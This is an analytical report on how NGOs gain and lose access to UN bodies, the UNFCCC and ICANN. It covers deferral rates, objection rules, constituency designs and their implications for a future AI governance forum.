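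An applicant that answers quickly can be considered again in the same session, but any member can then ask a new question. On 29 May, the committee reviewed organisations that had already replied during the session. The United Nations (2026) transcript shows that the chair was about to recommend the Canadian Bar Association when China asked about its participation in UN meetings in 2025, which left the application pending again.

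Applicants who travel to New York can also answer questions in person for up to ten minutes. On 19 May only one organisation had signed up, the Global Energy Interconnection Development and Cooperation Organization, which promotes linked power grids. The United States asked about the organisation's relationship with the State Grid Corporation of China, and its representative replied that this was "a repeated question". In 2025 India proposed cutting these hearings from five to three a session and admitting only applicants who had already replied in writing.

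The committee's recommendations then go to the full Economic and Social Council, which usually approves them without a vote. Outright refusals are rare. At its resumed 2024 session, the committee refused two organisations and closed the files of 45 others that had not answered its questions, according to the United Nations (2024).

A refusal can help an applicant, because it gives the Council a decision to overturn. In 2016 the committee turned down the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, for the fourth time. That July the group's supporters forced a vote in the Council and won, as Inter Press Service's *Small Win for NGOs as UN Members Try to Exclude Critical Voices* (2016) reports. The committee deferred the Dalit network's application for about fifteen years before rejecting it, and the network got its status less than three months after the rejection. The Council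 admitted eight other groups on the same day, including the Bahrain Center for Human Rights and Coptic Solidarity.

This route depends on a government's support. A committee member has to call the vote, as the United States did for groups working on human rights in North Korea and Iran, and someone has to gather votes in the Council. After the Dalit network had waited ten years, Denmark, where it is based, still did not speak in support of its application, according to ISHR's *Politics front and centre as human rights NGOs get deferred again*.

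### Approval rates in 2025 and 2026

New applicants do fairly well, but deferred applicants do badly. The table covers the last three sessions, with counts from ISHR's *Crucial questions on civil society engagement still open* (2025), its report on the January 2026 session, and its *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026). ISHR sends observers to the sessions and does its own counting.

| Session | New applications recommended | Deferred applications recommended | All applications recommended |
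|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed session, 2025 | 144 of 258 (56%) | 26 of 356 (7%) | 170 of 614 (28%) |
| Regular session, 2026 | 148 of 237 (62%) | 66 of 381 (17%) | 214 of 618 (35%) |
| Resumed session, 2026 | 71 of 102 (70%) | 19 of 361 (5%) | 90 of 463 (19%) |

For the 2025 session, ISHR gives an overall approval rate of 30.8 percent, but its own counts (170 out of 614) give 27.7 percent. It reports only percentages for the new and deferred groups, and the split in the table (144 and 26) is the one that fits both those percentages and the total of 170.

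The committee's overall pass rate is a poor measure of how strict it is, because the rate also depends on the mix of new and deferred applications. It fell from 35 to 19 percent between January and May 2026, mainly because there were far fewer new applications in May. With January's mix, May's pass rates would have given an overall rate of about 30 percent. New applicants did better in May than in January, so the rest of the fall came from deferred applicants, whose pass rate dropped from 17 to 5 percent, which ISHR calls a record low.

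### How long a deferred applicant waits

In May 2026 the committee recommended one in 19 deferred applicants. If every deferred applicant had that chance at every session, the average wait would be 19 sessions, or nine and a half years at two sessions a year. Half the applicants would be recommended within 13 sessions. At January's rate of 17.3 percent, the average wait would be just under six sessions, or about three years.

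The estimated wait depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. The two rates come from sessions four months apart and differ by a factor of three, so neither is a reliable forecast. Pooling them gives 85 approvals out of 742 and an average wait of a little over four years. Applicants' chances also differ. An organization whose website address didn't work can fix it and pass at the next session, while one that a member state wants to stop may never pass. Those still waiting after several years therefore probably have worse prospects than the average suggests.

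The calculation also assumes that no applicant gives up. In May the committee approved 19 deferred applications and closed 49 because the organisations had stopped answering. ISHR reports that two of the 49 had kept replying for more than eight years. In total, 68 of the 361 deferred applications left the queue in that session. If both rates held, a deferred applicant would leave after five or six sessions on average, but only 28 percent would leave with consultative status. The rest could apply again, because the committee closes files "without prejudice", but they would start from the beginning.

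### Who asks the questions

At the resumed session of 2025, questions from the United States caused nearly half of the deferrals, and questions from China caused almost a third. The United States asked no questions in January 2026 but asked them again in May. China, Pakistan and India together asked nearly half of the questions in January and over half in May.

The pass rate for deferred applicants was 7 percent in the first of these sessions, 17 percent in the one where the United States stayed silent, and 5 percent in the last. This is consistent with a single active member being able to delay a large share of the applications. Three sessions are too few to establish it, since the applicants and the other members' behaviour also changed.

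Many of the questions states ask look harmless. The United Nations' *(17th plenary meeting) Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, 2026 resumed session* (2026) records that on 19 May, China asked Cornell University for its work plan and asked the CyberPeace Institute, which studies cyberattacks, how it ensures its data are accurate. India asked the Zindagi Trust, a Pakistani education charity, how many schools it had adopted. China first asked the Euro-Mediterranean Human Rights Monitor for its financing plan. When the chair suggested rephrasing the question, the Chinese delegate requested 30 seconds to think, then asked whether the group still relied on donations.

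The longer the committee takes, the more out of date an applicant's file becomes, and the more there is to ask about its plans and accounts. An applicant that supplies its 2025 accounts can be asked for the 2026 ones a year later. On 29 May, China asked for the number and nationalities of a Turkish organisation's members. The chair pointed out that the application form already covers membership. The Chinese delegate answered that the organisation had applied in 2018 and its membership might have changed in nearly eight years.

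A state's reason for asking is often easy to guess. Armenia questioned one Turkish organisation after another, and Türkiye questioned the Armenian Bar Association. China asked the Uyghur Human Rights Project how it deals with its budget deficit. Bahrain asked ALQST, which documents abuses in Saudi Arabia, for its work plan and funding sources. Nicaragua asked the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights whether it planned to change its name to match the terms the UN uses. India asked another Dalit charity, Dalit Solidarity, who benefits from its sponsorship programme.

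Some questions do test whether an applicant meets the criteria. Britain asked how a Hong Kong company limited by shares could be a non-profit organisation, and why a renewable energy society in Chongqing spent over 70 percent of its budget on administration. India asked a Bhutanese horticultural association whether it had registered with the right authority. Without such questions, the committee would presumably admit some companies and some organisations that exist only on paper. But the procedure does not distinguish between a question about a company's legal form and one about next year's plans, and either is enough to postpone a decision by months.

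### Which causes wait longest

Human rights groups complain most, but according to CIVICUS the committee has also repeatedly obstructed organisations working on subjects including gender equality, sexual and reproductive health, and migration. CIVICUS also found that India, Nigeria and Sudan, all committee members at the time, routinely blocked groups working in their own countries. *China at the UN* describes Chinese diplomats blocking groups that work on North Korea and asking applicants to recognise Tibet and Taiwan as part of China.

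*A captured gatekeeper* (2022), from IDPC, a network of organisations that work on drug policy, found that groups in its field had increasing difficulty getting status. It also cites an ISHR count of 41 NGOs, in all fields, that had been waiting more than four years. In March 2026 the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs (VNGOC) and 125 other organisations wrote to the Secretary-General asking for clearer timelines and an end to repetitive questions (VNGOC, *Les ONG appellent à un processus d'accréditation auprès de l'ECOSOC plus équitable*, 2026). In June Israel's delegate complained of an apparent bias against Jewish and Israeli NGOs (United Nations transcript, 2026).

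Lists like these come from people with a stake in the matter, and they don't show how often comparable groups in other fields are approved. Measuring that requires coding every decision. Steinert built two datasets of the committee's decisions from 1998 to 2024 for *When Autocracies Dominate International Organizations*, which concludes that autocracies use the committee to "systematically defer and reject the applications of liberal NGOs". The paper also compares the committee with the full Council and with a large set of other international organisations. The comparison points to the committee's membership as the cause, because autocracies hold a disproportionate share of its seats.

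Symank (2017), in *A ‘Global Crackdown on Civil Society’*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Using the NGO Branch's data since 2009, Symank found no substantial change in the share of applications deferred, a slight rise in approvals relative to new applications, and no evidence that the committee had become more restrictive. Symank calls many of the NGOs' criticisms overly polemic. Symank wrote the paper while working at the NGO Branch, which serves the committee, but included a disclaimer that the views are the author's own.

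The two findings are compatible because Symank measured whether the total changed over time, while Steinert measured which organisations the committee holds back. A committee could approve the same share of applicants every year while stopping nearly all those that criticise its members. Steinert's question matters more for judging whose values reach the UN, but Symank's result is a reason not to assume that things were better before.

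An account based on autocracy doesn't easily explain the recent American questions. The United States caused more deferrals than China did in the resumed session of 2025, although Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political freedom, classes the United States as "free". Steinert's data end in 2024, so they don't cover that session. An elected government can also find some organisations inconvenient, and the committee gives it the same means of delaying them.

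### Why states say they need the power

Governments on the committee see status as a privilege that organisations can abuse. India said in May 2026 that more and more NGOs were letting "non-accredited elements" use their position, and it supported identifying "tainted NGOs". China wants accredited organisations to respect states' sovereignty and territorial integrity and not to undermine their security. The British delegate, who takes a much more favourable view of NGOs, also said that organisations should be active, independent and "non harmful".

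The concern about fraud has some basis. A UN grounds pass has a market value because it lets its holder into buildings where diplomats meet and can support a visa application. Speaking time at the Human Rights Council in Geneva is also valuable, and a largely inactive accredited organisation can lend its slots to someone else. In February 2026, Algeria alleged that the same individuals had spoken there for several organisations, and it named four accredited ones, from Mauritania, Switzerland, Mali and Senegal.

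The secretariat's first findings on these four were inconclusive. It said the UN's security investigators in Geneva were looking into the matter and that one person was already under review. In a few cases, staff had not changed a nameplate in time. One of the organisations acknowledged that some of its representatives held senior positions in other accredited NGOs. This may be bad practice, or just how small groups with few people in Geneva manage.

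A group's home government sometimes has information that the committee lacks. At the session that began in January 2026, the committee had just recommended a Philippine group, the Transnational Anti-Organized Crime Intelligence Group, after deferring its application since 2018. The Philippines, which isn't a committee member, then said that the group's certificate of incorporation had been revoked. If this is true, the committee was right not to proceed. But a government can revoke the certificate of any group it dislikes, and the committee can't independently check whether that happened here. It sent the group another question, which extended the application into its ninth year.

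### The 2026 decisions to remove status

Taking status away can be much quicker than granting it. On 26 January 2026, Algeria raised allegations against two organisations. It said that Il Cenacolo, based in Italy, was not on the Italian register of NGOs and had made politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council. It alleged that CIRAC, a Geneva group named after the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, was selling UN grounds passes and speaking on matters outside its expertise. Algeria asked both organisations for certificates, board resolutions and financial statements.

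That Friday, Algeria called for votes. Both organisations had sent some information, which Algeria considered insufficient. CIRAC's reply had arrived that morning in French, and Switzerland asked the committee to wait for a translation. Israel moved to adjourn the decision and lost. The committee then voted 11 to 4, with Georgia abstaining and three members absent, to withdraw Il Cenacolo's status and suspend CIRAC's for a year. Chile, Costa Rica, Israel and Britain voted against. Il Cenacolo could not reapply for at least three years.

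The Council took up the recommendations on 10 June. Switzerland, speaking for itself and 35 other states, said that the organisations had received no clear written reasons and that the committee had looked at their answers for only a few hours. It added that the committee had last used such measures in 2021 (full text in Sweden Abroad, *Joint Statement at the ECOSOC Management Segment*, 2026). But when the Council's president asked for objections, nobody spoke, and the Council adopted both decisions without a vote.

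Algeria then gave a speech defending the process (United Nations, 2026). It said that four days is the standard period for a reply, that none of the members who voted against had asked it for clarification during that time, and that the proceedings had been broadcast. It also argued that a vote of 11 to 4 is as valid as a consensus, and that voting prevents any one member from holding a veto. Voting does prevent this, and applicants delayed by one state's questions might prefer that the committee vote more often.

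Algeria told the Council that only committee members receive the full evidence files, so observer states don't have them. The public can't see the files either, so a broadcast doesn't let anyone watching check the case. Resolution 1996/31 entitles an organisation facing suspension or withdrawal of its consultative status to written reasons and a chance to respond, but a few hours is very little time to prepare a response in a second language.

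The Council suspended CIRAC before the inquiry into the group was finished. On 29 May, four months after the committee's vote, Algeria was still asking CIRAC about its board, its speakers and a leadership dispute. By then the secretariat had told members about a 2019 letter, apparently from the group's founder, which nobody had considered because of a transmission problem. The letter might strengthen the case against CIRAC, but it would have been better to read it before voting.

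Algeria handled the four other organisations more slowly, through written questions over several months. It reported that several people had spoken for the Malian organisation without being on its official list of representatives. It then asked the secretariat not to give the organisation the names Algeria was checking, at least for now. An organisation can't easily explain why somebody spoke on its behalf without knowing who it was, though there may be good reasons to withhold names in a fraud investigation.

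Far more organisations lose their status over paperwork. Those with general or special status must report on their activities every four years. At its May 2026 session, the committee listed 340 organisations for suspension and 148 for withdrawal of status because their reports were overdue, and 56 for reinstatement because they had caught up. Some of the 148 have probably closed down. Others may be small groups where the person who knew about the report has left, but nobody has counted how many.

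### The committee from 2027 to 2030

The Council elected the next committee on 8 April 2026. There were 20 candidates for 19 seats, and only Belarus lost, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Repressive states secure most seats on UN’s NGO Committee* (2026). The UN's five regional groups share out the seats, and four of them nominated only as many candidates as they had seats, so their members were effectively chosen within the group before the Council voted.

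Nine states are staying on: Cameroon, China, Cuba, India, Israel, Nicaragua, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten are joining: Côte d'Ivoire, Estonia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Sudan, Tunisia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Algeria and Pakistan are leaving, and so are Chile and Costa Rica, which cast two of the four votes against the removals in January.

Of the 19 new members, Freedom House rates five "free", six "partly free" and eight "not free". ISHR's *Uncompetitive election lands 13 States with troubled relationship with civil society* uses ratings by CIVICUS, which class civic space in 13 of the 19 as "closed" or "repressed". These ratings describe how governments treat organisations at home, so they are only a rough guide to what those governments do in New York. The record of questions is a better guide, and it suggests that little will change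 for applicants, because three of the four states that asked the most in 2025 and 2026 will remain members.

Changing the procedure might help more than changing the members. In CIVICUS's interview *The NGO Committee must be reformed*, Maithili Pai of ISHR suggests letting applicants answer online, limiting questions to the grounds in resolution 1996/31 and giving the secretariat a larger role in the assessment. In the longer term, an independent expert body could take over. Pai acknowledges that any serious reform needs the agreement of the committee's members, including those who benefit from the present rules. The resolution already requires the committee to consult NGOs before each session, but according to Pai it has done so twice since 1996.

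### The no-objection rule at the cybersecurity talks

Many UN meetings vet organisations that lack consultative status under a no-objection rule rather than through the committee. They circulate a list of applicants to all member states, and a single objection is enough to remove a name. This is much faster than the committee, since states have only a few weeks to respond, but a refusal is usually final for that meeting.

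In a field close to AI, states could keep some civil society organisations out of the UN working group on the security of digital technologies, which met from 2021 to 2025. After months of argument about who could attend, states agreed a compromise in April 2022. Organisations with consultative status could attend, and others could attend if no state objected. An objecting state had to notify the chair, but giving a general reason was optional. Before the July 2022 session, Russia objected to 27 organisations and Ukraine to five, which kept all 32 out of the formal meetings. Excluded groups could still speak at informal sessions held by the chair, but governments did not have to attend.

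The arrangement makes consultative status more valuable because it lets an organisation skip the no-objection round. A delay in the committee can therefore leave an organisation open to objections elsewhere. The CyberPeace Institute needs ECOSOC's approval to be sure of a seat at cybersecurity meetings, and China asked it about its data in May 2026. A state that wants to keep such a group out of the talks can question it in the committee and object to it at the talks.

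In July 2025 states agreed on a permanent successor to the working group, called the Global Mechanism, which started work in 2026. It keeps the no-objection rule for organisations without consultative status, and objecting states still don't have to disclose their reasons. Its rules matter to anyone drafting similar rules for an AI forum, because diplomats tend to copy language that other states have already accepted.

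A serious argument for letting every state veto outside organisations is that this can be necessary to get all the states to attend security talks. Such talks are of little use if a major power stays away, and a government may well stay away if it can't exclude an organisation it regards as an arm of a rival. Some applicants may really be fronts. The argument is weaker for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose mandate excludes military uses.

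### The one-third rule at the climate talks

The climate convention makes it much harder for states to block an organisation. Under Article 7(6), a qualified organisation that asks to attend may be admitted "unless at least one third of the Parties present object". With 193 states present, 65 would have to object, so no government can exclude an organisation on its own.

If each of 193 states independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a given applicant, the chance that none would object would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 percent. A no-objection rule would therefore exclude about six applicants out of seven, even though each state would accept 99 percent of all applicants. Under the one-third rule, an applicant would face about two objections on average and would be rejected only if 65 states objected, which would practically never happen.

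Real objections aren't independent, because most applicants annoy no government and a few annoy several at once. Suppose that 80 percent of applicants never draw an objection, while the other 20 percent, the controversial ones, face a 5 percent chance of one from each state. The average chance is still 1 percent. About 80 percent of applicants now get through a no-objection rule, up from 14 percent, but almost none of the controversial ones do. The overall pass rate therefore makes the rule look mild even though it excludes almost everyone who has criticised a government.

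The table gives the pass rates for both kinds of applicant under four rules. The probabilities are invented, and in the last row, a question in the Committee on NGOs counts as an objection that lasts for one session.

| What stops an applicant | Chance of passing if each state objects with probability 1% | Chance of passing if each state objects with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One objection among 193 states | 14% | Less than 0.01% |
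| Five objections among 193 states | 95% | 3% |
| Objections from one third of 193 states | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One question from 19 committee members (delay only) | 83% | 38% |

Requiring five objections to block an applicant is a reasonable compromise in the first column, but it does very little for controversial applicants. A group that one government in 20 dislikes will face nine or ten objections on average. A threshold of 20 objections would let nearly all such groups in. A drafter who wants to protect critics therefore has to base the threshold on the most controversial acceptable applicant rather than the average one.

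If the committee's 19 members questioned deferred applicants equally often and independently, each would have to question only about one in seven to produce May's pass rate of 5 percent. In fact, a few members ask most of the questions, so some of the others must ask far fewer.

States also coordinate. If 193 governments formed ten blocs, and each bloc had a 1 percent chance of objecting, about 90 percent of applicants would pass a no-objection rule, because there would be only ten separate chances of an objection rather than 193. Under a one-third rule, blocs make rejection more likely, because they are the only realistic way to reach the threshold. In 2016 Egypt, writing on behalf of 51 states in the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, objected to 11 gay and transgender organisations that wanted to attend a General Assembly meeting on AIDS. Under the no-objection rule, any one of those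 states could have blocked them. Under a one-third rule, the 51 would have failed if all 193 states were present, but succeeded if no more than 153 were.

A one-third rule mostly moves vetting to the secretariat, which at the climate talks turns away most applicants before states see them. The rule is also badly suited to fraud, because a government with proof that an organisation sells passes would need 64 others to agree before anything happened. A forum could send factual allegations of this kind to an investigator, with a deadline and a right of reply, and count states' objections only when they concern what an organisation stands for.

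## Grouping organisations into constituencies and giving them votes

After the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, 2,902 NGOs had admission to the UN climate talks, and the convention's core budget paid for two people to deal with observers. Two people can't handle every NGO's requests for rooms, tickets and speaking slots, so the secretariat works mainly through nine constituencies, each of which gathers one kind of NGO. An interest without a constituency therefore struggles to get heard, however many organisations share it. At the domain-name body ICANN, groups have also had votes, and their members have fought for years over how to divide the groups.

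### What constituencies do at the climate talks

Each constituency has its own rules and its own contact people, called focal points. Focal points nominate speakers, help fill restricted meetings and pass on official messages. UNFCCC staff wrote in 2022 that they could not maintain effective contact with observers without focal points. In return, a constituency gets a meeting room for an hour a day during the conference and chances to address governments in plenary. The nine constituencies used 58 such chances in Glasgow, up from 16 in 2019.

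Speaking time goes to constituencies, so each organisation in a small constituency gets a larger share. The admitted NGOs include about 84 environmental organisations for every trade union body, so if each constituency makes one statement, a union body's share of its statement is about 84 times an environmental organisation's. That isn't obviously unfair, since a union federation can have many members, and dividing time by number of organisations would reward whoever founded the most NGOs. But it means an organisation's share of speaking time depends heavily on which constituencies are recognised.

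The nine constituencies are environmental groups, business, research institutes, trade unions, farmers, indigenous peoples, local authorities, women and youth. They match the "major groups" that governments named at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio.

### The disability caucus

Organisations of disabled people want to become the tenth constituency. For now they have a caucus, one of the "informal groups" that the secretariat recognises when the nine constituencies don't adequately cover a subject. Faith groups, parliamentarians and education NGOs gained this standing in 2014. An informal group gets a room and can address the part of the conference that ministers attend, but has no regular slot to speak alongside the constituencies in other plenary meetings.

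Accounts differ on when the caucus was recognised. The Associated Press's *People with disabilities gained a voice in global climate talks* (Costley and de Miguel, 2022) dates its recognition to 2021, while the secretariat's own 2022 note describes it as still forming. In September 2024, eight disability organisations complained of bureaucratic obstacles to constituency status, according to Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum and seven other organisations call for equitable participation*. Two months later, Nadia Hadad asked for a constituency when she spoke for the caucus at the Baku conference. CBM UK's *Historic Breakthrough* (2026) announced official recognition in the last week of February 2026. The secretariat probably treated the caucus as an informal group for several years before formally recognising it as one.

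The 2026 recognition did not make it a constituency. The European Disability Forum's *Persons with disabilities must be included in UN climate negotiations* argues that full status would guarantee representation throughout the process and give better access to the negotiations. Antonucci Rezende (2026) reports in *COP31* that the forum was still complaining at the time of the Antalya conference in November 2026 that climate policies, funding and decisions too often overlook disabled people.

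The caucus has more than 120 member organisations, but the convention has admitted only 12 of them, according to International Disability Alliance's *Climate action*. That may not be too few for a constituency, since the trade union constituency had only about 15 admitted organisations in 2021.

The secretariat wants to admit new groups without increasing the total number of observers, so a tenth constituency would have to take time and places from the other nine. With equal shares, each would lose a tenth of its speaking time, which seems bearable. If the three older informal groups also became constituencies, each of the nine would lose almost a third.

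### Environmental groups outside the two networks

Belonging to a constituency doesn't guarantee a say in it either. Two networks represent the environmental constituency. Of the 732 environmental organisations at Glasgow, 118 belonged to Climate Action Network, 16 belonged to Demand Climate Justice, and the other 598, or 82 percent, belonged to neither. The secretariat hands out this constituency's tickets to restricted meetings itself when it has enough staff. Otherwise the tickets go to the two networks.

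This is probably less serious than it looks. Many of the 598 may have come for side events, and the secretariat complains that thousands of attendees take no part in the work between conferences. The networks coordinate the organisations that do take part in that work. The unaffiliated share also falls to 73 percent if we count delegates instead of organisations, because network members brought about eight delegates each and the others fewer than five. But a small environmental group that came to follow the negotiations could still depend for its access on a network it had never joined.

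### Civil society's own mechanism at the food security committee

When governments reformed the UN's Committee on World Food Security in 2009, they left civil society to organise itself. Civil society formed an autonomous mechanism with 11 constituencies, which holds a forum open to everyone in the mechanism before each annual session of the committee. Its members take part in the committee as "participants" and have more chances to speak than observers usually do, but governments still make the decisions.

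The mechanism's 11 constituencies include small farmers, fishers, herders, farm workers, landless people and city dwellers who can't get enough food. NGOs in general are only one of the 11. Small farmers have four seats on the committee that runs the mechanism, each other constituency has two, and regions have another 17. Of the three designs compared here, this one comes closest to giving more voice to people who are affected more. Companies have a separate mechanism, so they don't compete for these seats.

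The design may be hard to copy at a large conference. One recent session of the food committee had 220 participants, including governments, according to the UNFCCC's note, while observers requested some 30,000 places at Glasgow. Self-organisation also favours those who organise first, because the founders of a mechanism decide which groups it includes, and a group that forms later has to persuade them or their successors to include it.

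### ICANN's promise of equal votes

Until 2009, six constituencies elected most members of ICANN's council for policy on domains such as .com. Five were commercial: the companies that run domains (registries), the companies that sell them (registrars), internet providers, business users and trademark owners. The sixth was the Noncommercial Users Constituency (NCUC), whose members included universities and civil liberties groups. Gross, who took part in these disputes on NCUC's side, complains of this 5 to 1 ratio. The trade press article *Non-commercial groups oppose changes in ICANN committee* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2009) gives the same count.

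The London School of Economics reviewed the system in 2006 and recommended three larger groups, for domain suppliers, business and civil society. By its figures, NCUC had 44 of the 227 voting members in the six constituencies, or 19 percent. As one of six constituencies, NCUC already had a 17 percent share, roughly what its membership would justify. The case for a larger share had to rest on noncommercial internet users, most of whom belong to no constituency. A committee of ICANN's board accepted this argument in 2008, writing that balance between commercial and noncommercial domain holders "only reflects a sense of equity".

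The new council had one house for suppliers and one for users. In the users' house, commercial and noncommercial groups would have six seats each, and ICANN's nominating committee would fill a thirteenth. The two groups were equal only within that house. Counting the suppliers' six seats, commercial interests would have 12 seats to the noncommercial side's six, still a large improvement on 5 to 1.

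### The dispute over the noncommercial charter

According to Gross, business and trademark groups objected that NCUC was too small and narrow to deserve six seats. NCUC responded by recruiting, and grew from 51 members in November 2008 to 142 the following August. It had also begun to admit individuals, who made up 69 of the 142, so the number of organisations rose from 51 to 73. It did this without money from ICANN. The review had put NCUC's maximum annual revenue at $2,850, against $38,000 for the business constituency.

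The two sides also disagreed about how to elect the six. NCUC wanted all noncommercial members to vote in a single pool. ICANN's staff and a board committee wanted constituencies to be the basic unit and their representatives to negotiate over seats. NCUC's *Call to the ICANN Board to Correct Problems with the NCSG Charter* (2009) predicts that the constituency model would cause constant infighting and make it harder for new groups to form. The letter also points out that the board had let registries and registrars organise without constituencies.

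The board's side also had a serious argument that new constituencies needed fair representation. In a single pool, the largest faction can take every seat, and a small new group, such as one for consumers, might never elect anyone.

On 30 July 2009 the board approved a transitional charter by ten votes to three, according to ICANN (2009). NCUC would elect three of the six councillors, and the board would appoint the other three for two years. A fourth director, who had missed the vote, later recorded a dissent about the board's role in appointments.

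Relations were poor by then. NCUC's letter asked the board not to recognise any new constituencies for a year, until a permanent charter had settled their role. The board concluded that NCUC opposed new constituencies. Gross (2009) denied this in *Board Response to NCUC Letter on NCSG Charter* and said that new ones could come the next month. That is hard to reconcile with the letter, although NCUC's reason for waiting was sensible.

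### The three appointed councillors

ICANN's official reason for the appointments was that noncommercial participation was "not yet sufficiently diverse or robust" to fill all six seats. The announcement, circulated by de Saint Géry (2009) as *Apply Now For GNSO Council Non Commercial Seats*, describes the arrangement as temporary, with new constituencies expected to take over. NCUC answered that the 2006 review had found that its membership closely matched the distribution of internet users in four of ICANN's five regions.

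Only 14 people applied. The board chose Rafik Dammak, a Tunisian student in Tokyo; Debra Hughes, a lawyer at the American Red Cross; and Rosemary Sinclair, who ran an Australian association of telecommunications users. Gross says trademark and business interests hand-picked Hughes and Sinclair.

Roberto Gaetano, who chaired the board committee that recommended them, gave a different account in a message reproduced in *Board appointments to fill 3 non-commercial seats on the new Council* (Doria, 2009). He said the committee wanted an African because none of NCUC's councillors came from Africa. It knew that Sinclair's employer mainly served business users, but hoped that Sinclair, who also led an international federation of user groups, would help build a consumer constituency. People had often named the Red Cross as the kind of organisation ICANN should attract, and Gross had recently told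 board members that the Red Cross had joined NCUC.

Avri Doria, an academic and NCUC member, welcomed the news. Noncommercial users finally had six seats, and two of the three appointees were NCUC members.

### The board election of 2011

In May 2011 the users' house elected a member of ICANN's board. Doria stood for the noncommercial side against Bill Graham, the commercial side's nominee. Graham won by eight votes to five (Mueller 2011, *NCPH Election for BOARD SEAT 14*). Mueller, a co-founder of NCUC, wrote that two noncommercial councillors had switched from Doria to Graham in the second round, and asked them to explain. Gross identifies them as Hughes and Sinclair, and says both had promised to support Doria and neither ever explained.

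The vote count is consistent with this account. Six commercial councillors and two noncommercial ones make eight, which leaves four noncommercial councillors and the nominating committee's appointee for Doria. The commercial and noncommercial groups nominally had six votes each, but only four of those twelve votes went to Doria.

A candidate needed eight of the 13 votes, so Gross is wrong that Doria needed only the six noncommercial ones. With all six and the nominating committee's appointee, Doria would have had seven, and neither side could have won without somebody crossing over. The two councillors therefore gave Graham the seat, but Doria would not have won just by keeping their votes.

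Graham was also an unusual "commercial candidate". Murphy (2011), in *Graham beats Doria to ICANN board*, notes that Graham had just retired from the Internet Society, a nonprofit, and had earlier worked on telecommunications policy for the Canadian government. In another message headed *NCPH Election for BOARD SEAT 14*, the chair of the business constituency pointed out that board members don't represent the groups that elect them. So the vote is poor evidence that noncommercial interests lost on any particular policy, though it is much better evidence about appointments. Gaetano had said that Hughes would sit on the council as a representative of the Red Cross, while the board's resolution asked the appointees to lead the noncommercial group. The group's other members had not chosen the appointees and could not remove them.

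### The not-for-profit constituency

While serving as an appointed councillor, Hughes helped found a second noncommercial constituency, the Not-for-Profit Operational Concerns Constituency (NPOC). Gross describes it as a Trojan horse for big brands. In Gross's account, trademark lawyers recruited mostly large, North American nonprofits that wanted stronger trademark rights, and one lawyer applied to cast the votes of several clients.

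In *Request for Board Approval of the NPOC Charter on Friday*, Hughes (2011) tells the board that some 30 organisations across all five regions are interested, that monthly meetings have been held for more than a year, and that the list of members is public. Gross directly contradicts the last claim, saying there was no transparency about membership.

The board approved NPOC on 24 June 2011. ICANN's *Proposal for a Not-for-Profit Operational Concerns Constituency in the GNSO* (2011) cites "consistently favorable" public comments, while Gross says the only support in them came from brand owners and large commercial interests. Both may be right, because describing the comments as favourable doesn't identify who sent them. Doria, who by then chaired the whole noncommercial group, welcomed NPOC as the first new constituency since the council began.

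The members had a real problem with fake charity websites. Managing IP's *Nonprofit organisations get their own voice at INTA* describes how Hughes learned during a trademark conference that several websites were posing as Red Cross pages for its Japanese appeal. Hughes and about a dozen colleagues went to the lobby to write legal letters and get the sites shut down. Donors benefit when a charity can do that quickly. But a rule that makes it easy to close a fake charity site may also make it easy to close a critic's site, which worries the civil liberties groups in NCUC. Charities and civil liberties groups are both noncommercial, but neither can represent the other on this question.

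### How the noncommercial group works now

On the day it approved NPOC, the board also approved a permanent charter for the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG), to which both NPOC and NCUC belong. Its voting rules were largely what NCUC had wanted. Under NCSG's *Charter*, still posted in August 2026, all members vote together to elect all six councillors. An individual has one vote, a small organisation two and a large organisation four. No more than two councillors should come from one region. Constituencies have no votes of their own, but each has two seats on the executive committee and two on the policy committee.

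The first election under this charter, in October 2011, showed both the strength and the weakness of a single pool. The appointees finally had to seek votes from the people they represented, and members kept Dammak and rejected Hughes, according to NCSG (2011). NPOC asked the board to cancel the results, but the board referred the request to ICANN's ombudsman and the results stood.

NPOC had reason to be disappointed by the result, but not to have the election cancelled. Four seats were open and each voter had to back four candidates, so the 488 weighted votes came from members with a combined voting weight of 122, who numbered fewer than 122. Hughes got 31 votes, equal to a quarter of that weight, and Alain Berranger, an early chair of NPOC, got 27. Neither won a seat, since all four winners had at least 88. If voters had ranked the candidates and ICANN had counted the ballots proportionally,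 anyone with more than a fifth of the first preferences would have been sure of a seat. Gross had feared that NPOC would capture the whole group within a couple of years, but the danger in this election was that a sizeable minority would elect nobody.

The charter deals with trade associations better than the climate talks do. It excludes organisations that advocate for commercial entities, even if they are nonprofit in form, and gives a chamber of commerce as an example. It is less open to new constituencies, which the executive committee must approve by full consensus before the board ratifies them. A single representative of an existing constituency can therefore block a newcomer, much as one state can under a no-objection rule. The newcomer can appeal to all the members but needs the support of 60 percent of them. A planned consumer constituency never got past the candidate stage, and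 NCUC and NPOC remain the only two constituencies.

NPOC is now called the Not-for-Profit Organizations Constituency. Under its charter (NPOC, 2022), it still focuses on the practical problems that nonprofits have with domain names, and it normally accepts only registered organisations. Individuals and most unregistered groups have to join NCUC or the wider group directly.

| Design choice | Climate talks | ICANN's noncommercial group | Food security committee |
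|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the groups | The UN's list of nine, plus informal groups | Members who petition to form one | Civil society itself |
| How groups share power | Each constituency gets speaking slots, and none has a vote | All members elect six councillors in one pool, and constituencies have equal seats on internal committees | Each constituency has reserved seats on the committee that runs the mechanism, with extra seats for small farmers |
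| Who approves a new group | The secretariat | Existing constituencies, then ICANN's board | The mechanism |
| Who picks the representatives | Each constituency | All members for the council, each constituency for the committees | The constituencies and regions |

### Which groups an AI forum would need

The Global Dialogue in Geneva put civil society under "Others" at registration, and the co-chairs picked the session leaders. Giving civil society its own category would be an improvement, but a single category would hide serious disagreements. A group worried about dangerous AI may want governments to restrict the release of powerful models, while a free-software group wants anyone to be able to download and study them. A writers' union wants payment for training data, and a library association wants copying for research to stay free. An organisation of blind people may want software that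 describes faces in photographs, while a privacy group may want that software banned. One speaker can't honestly present both sides of any of these disagreements in three minutes, and would probably call for something everyone accepts, such as more transparency.

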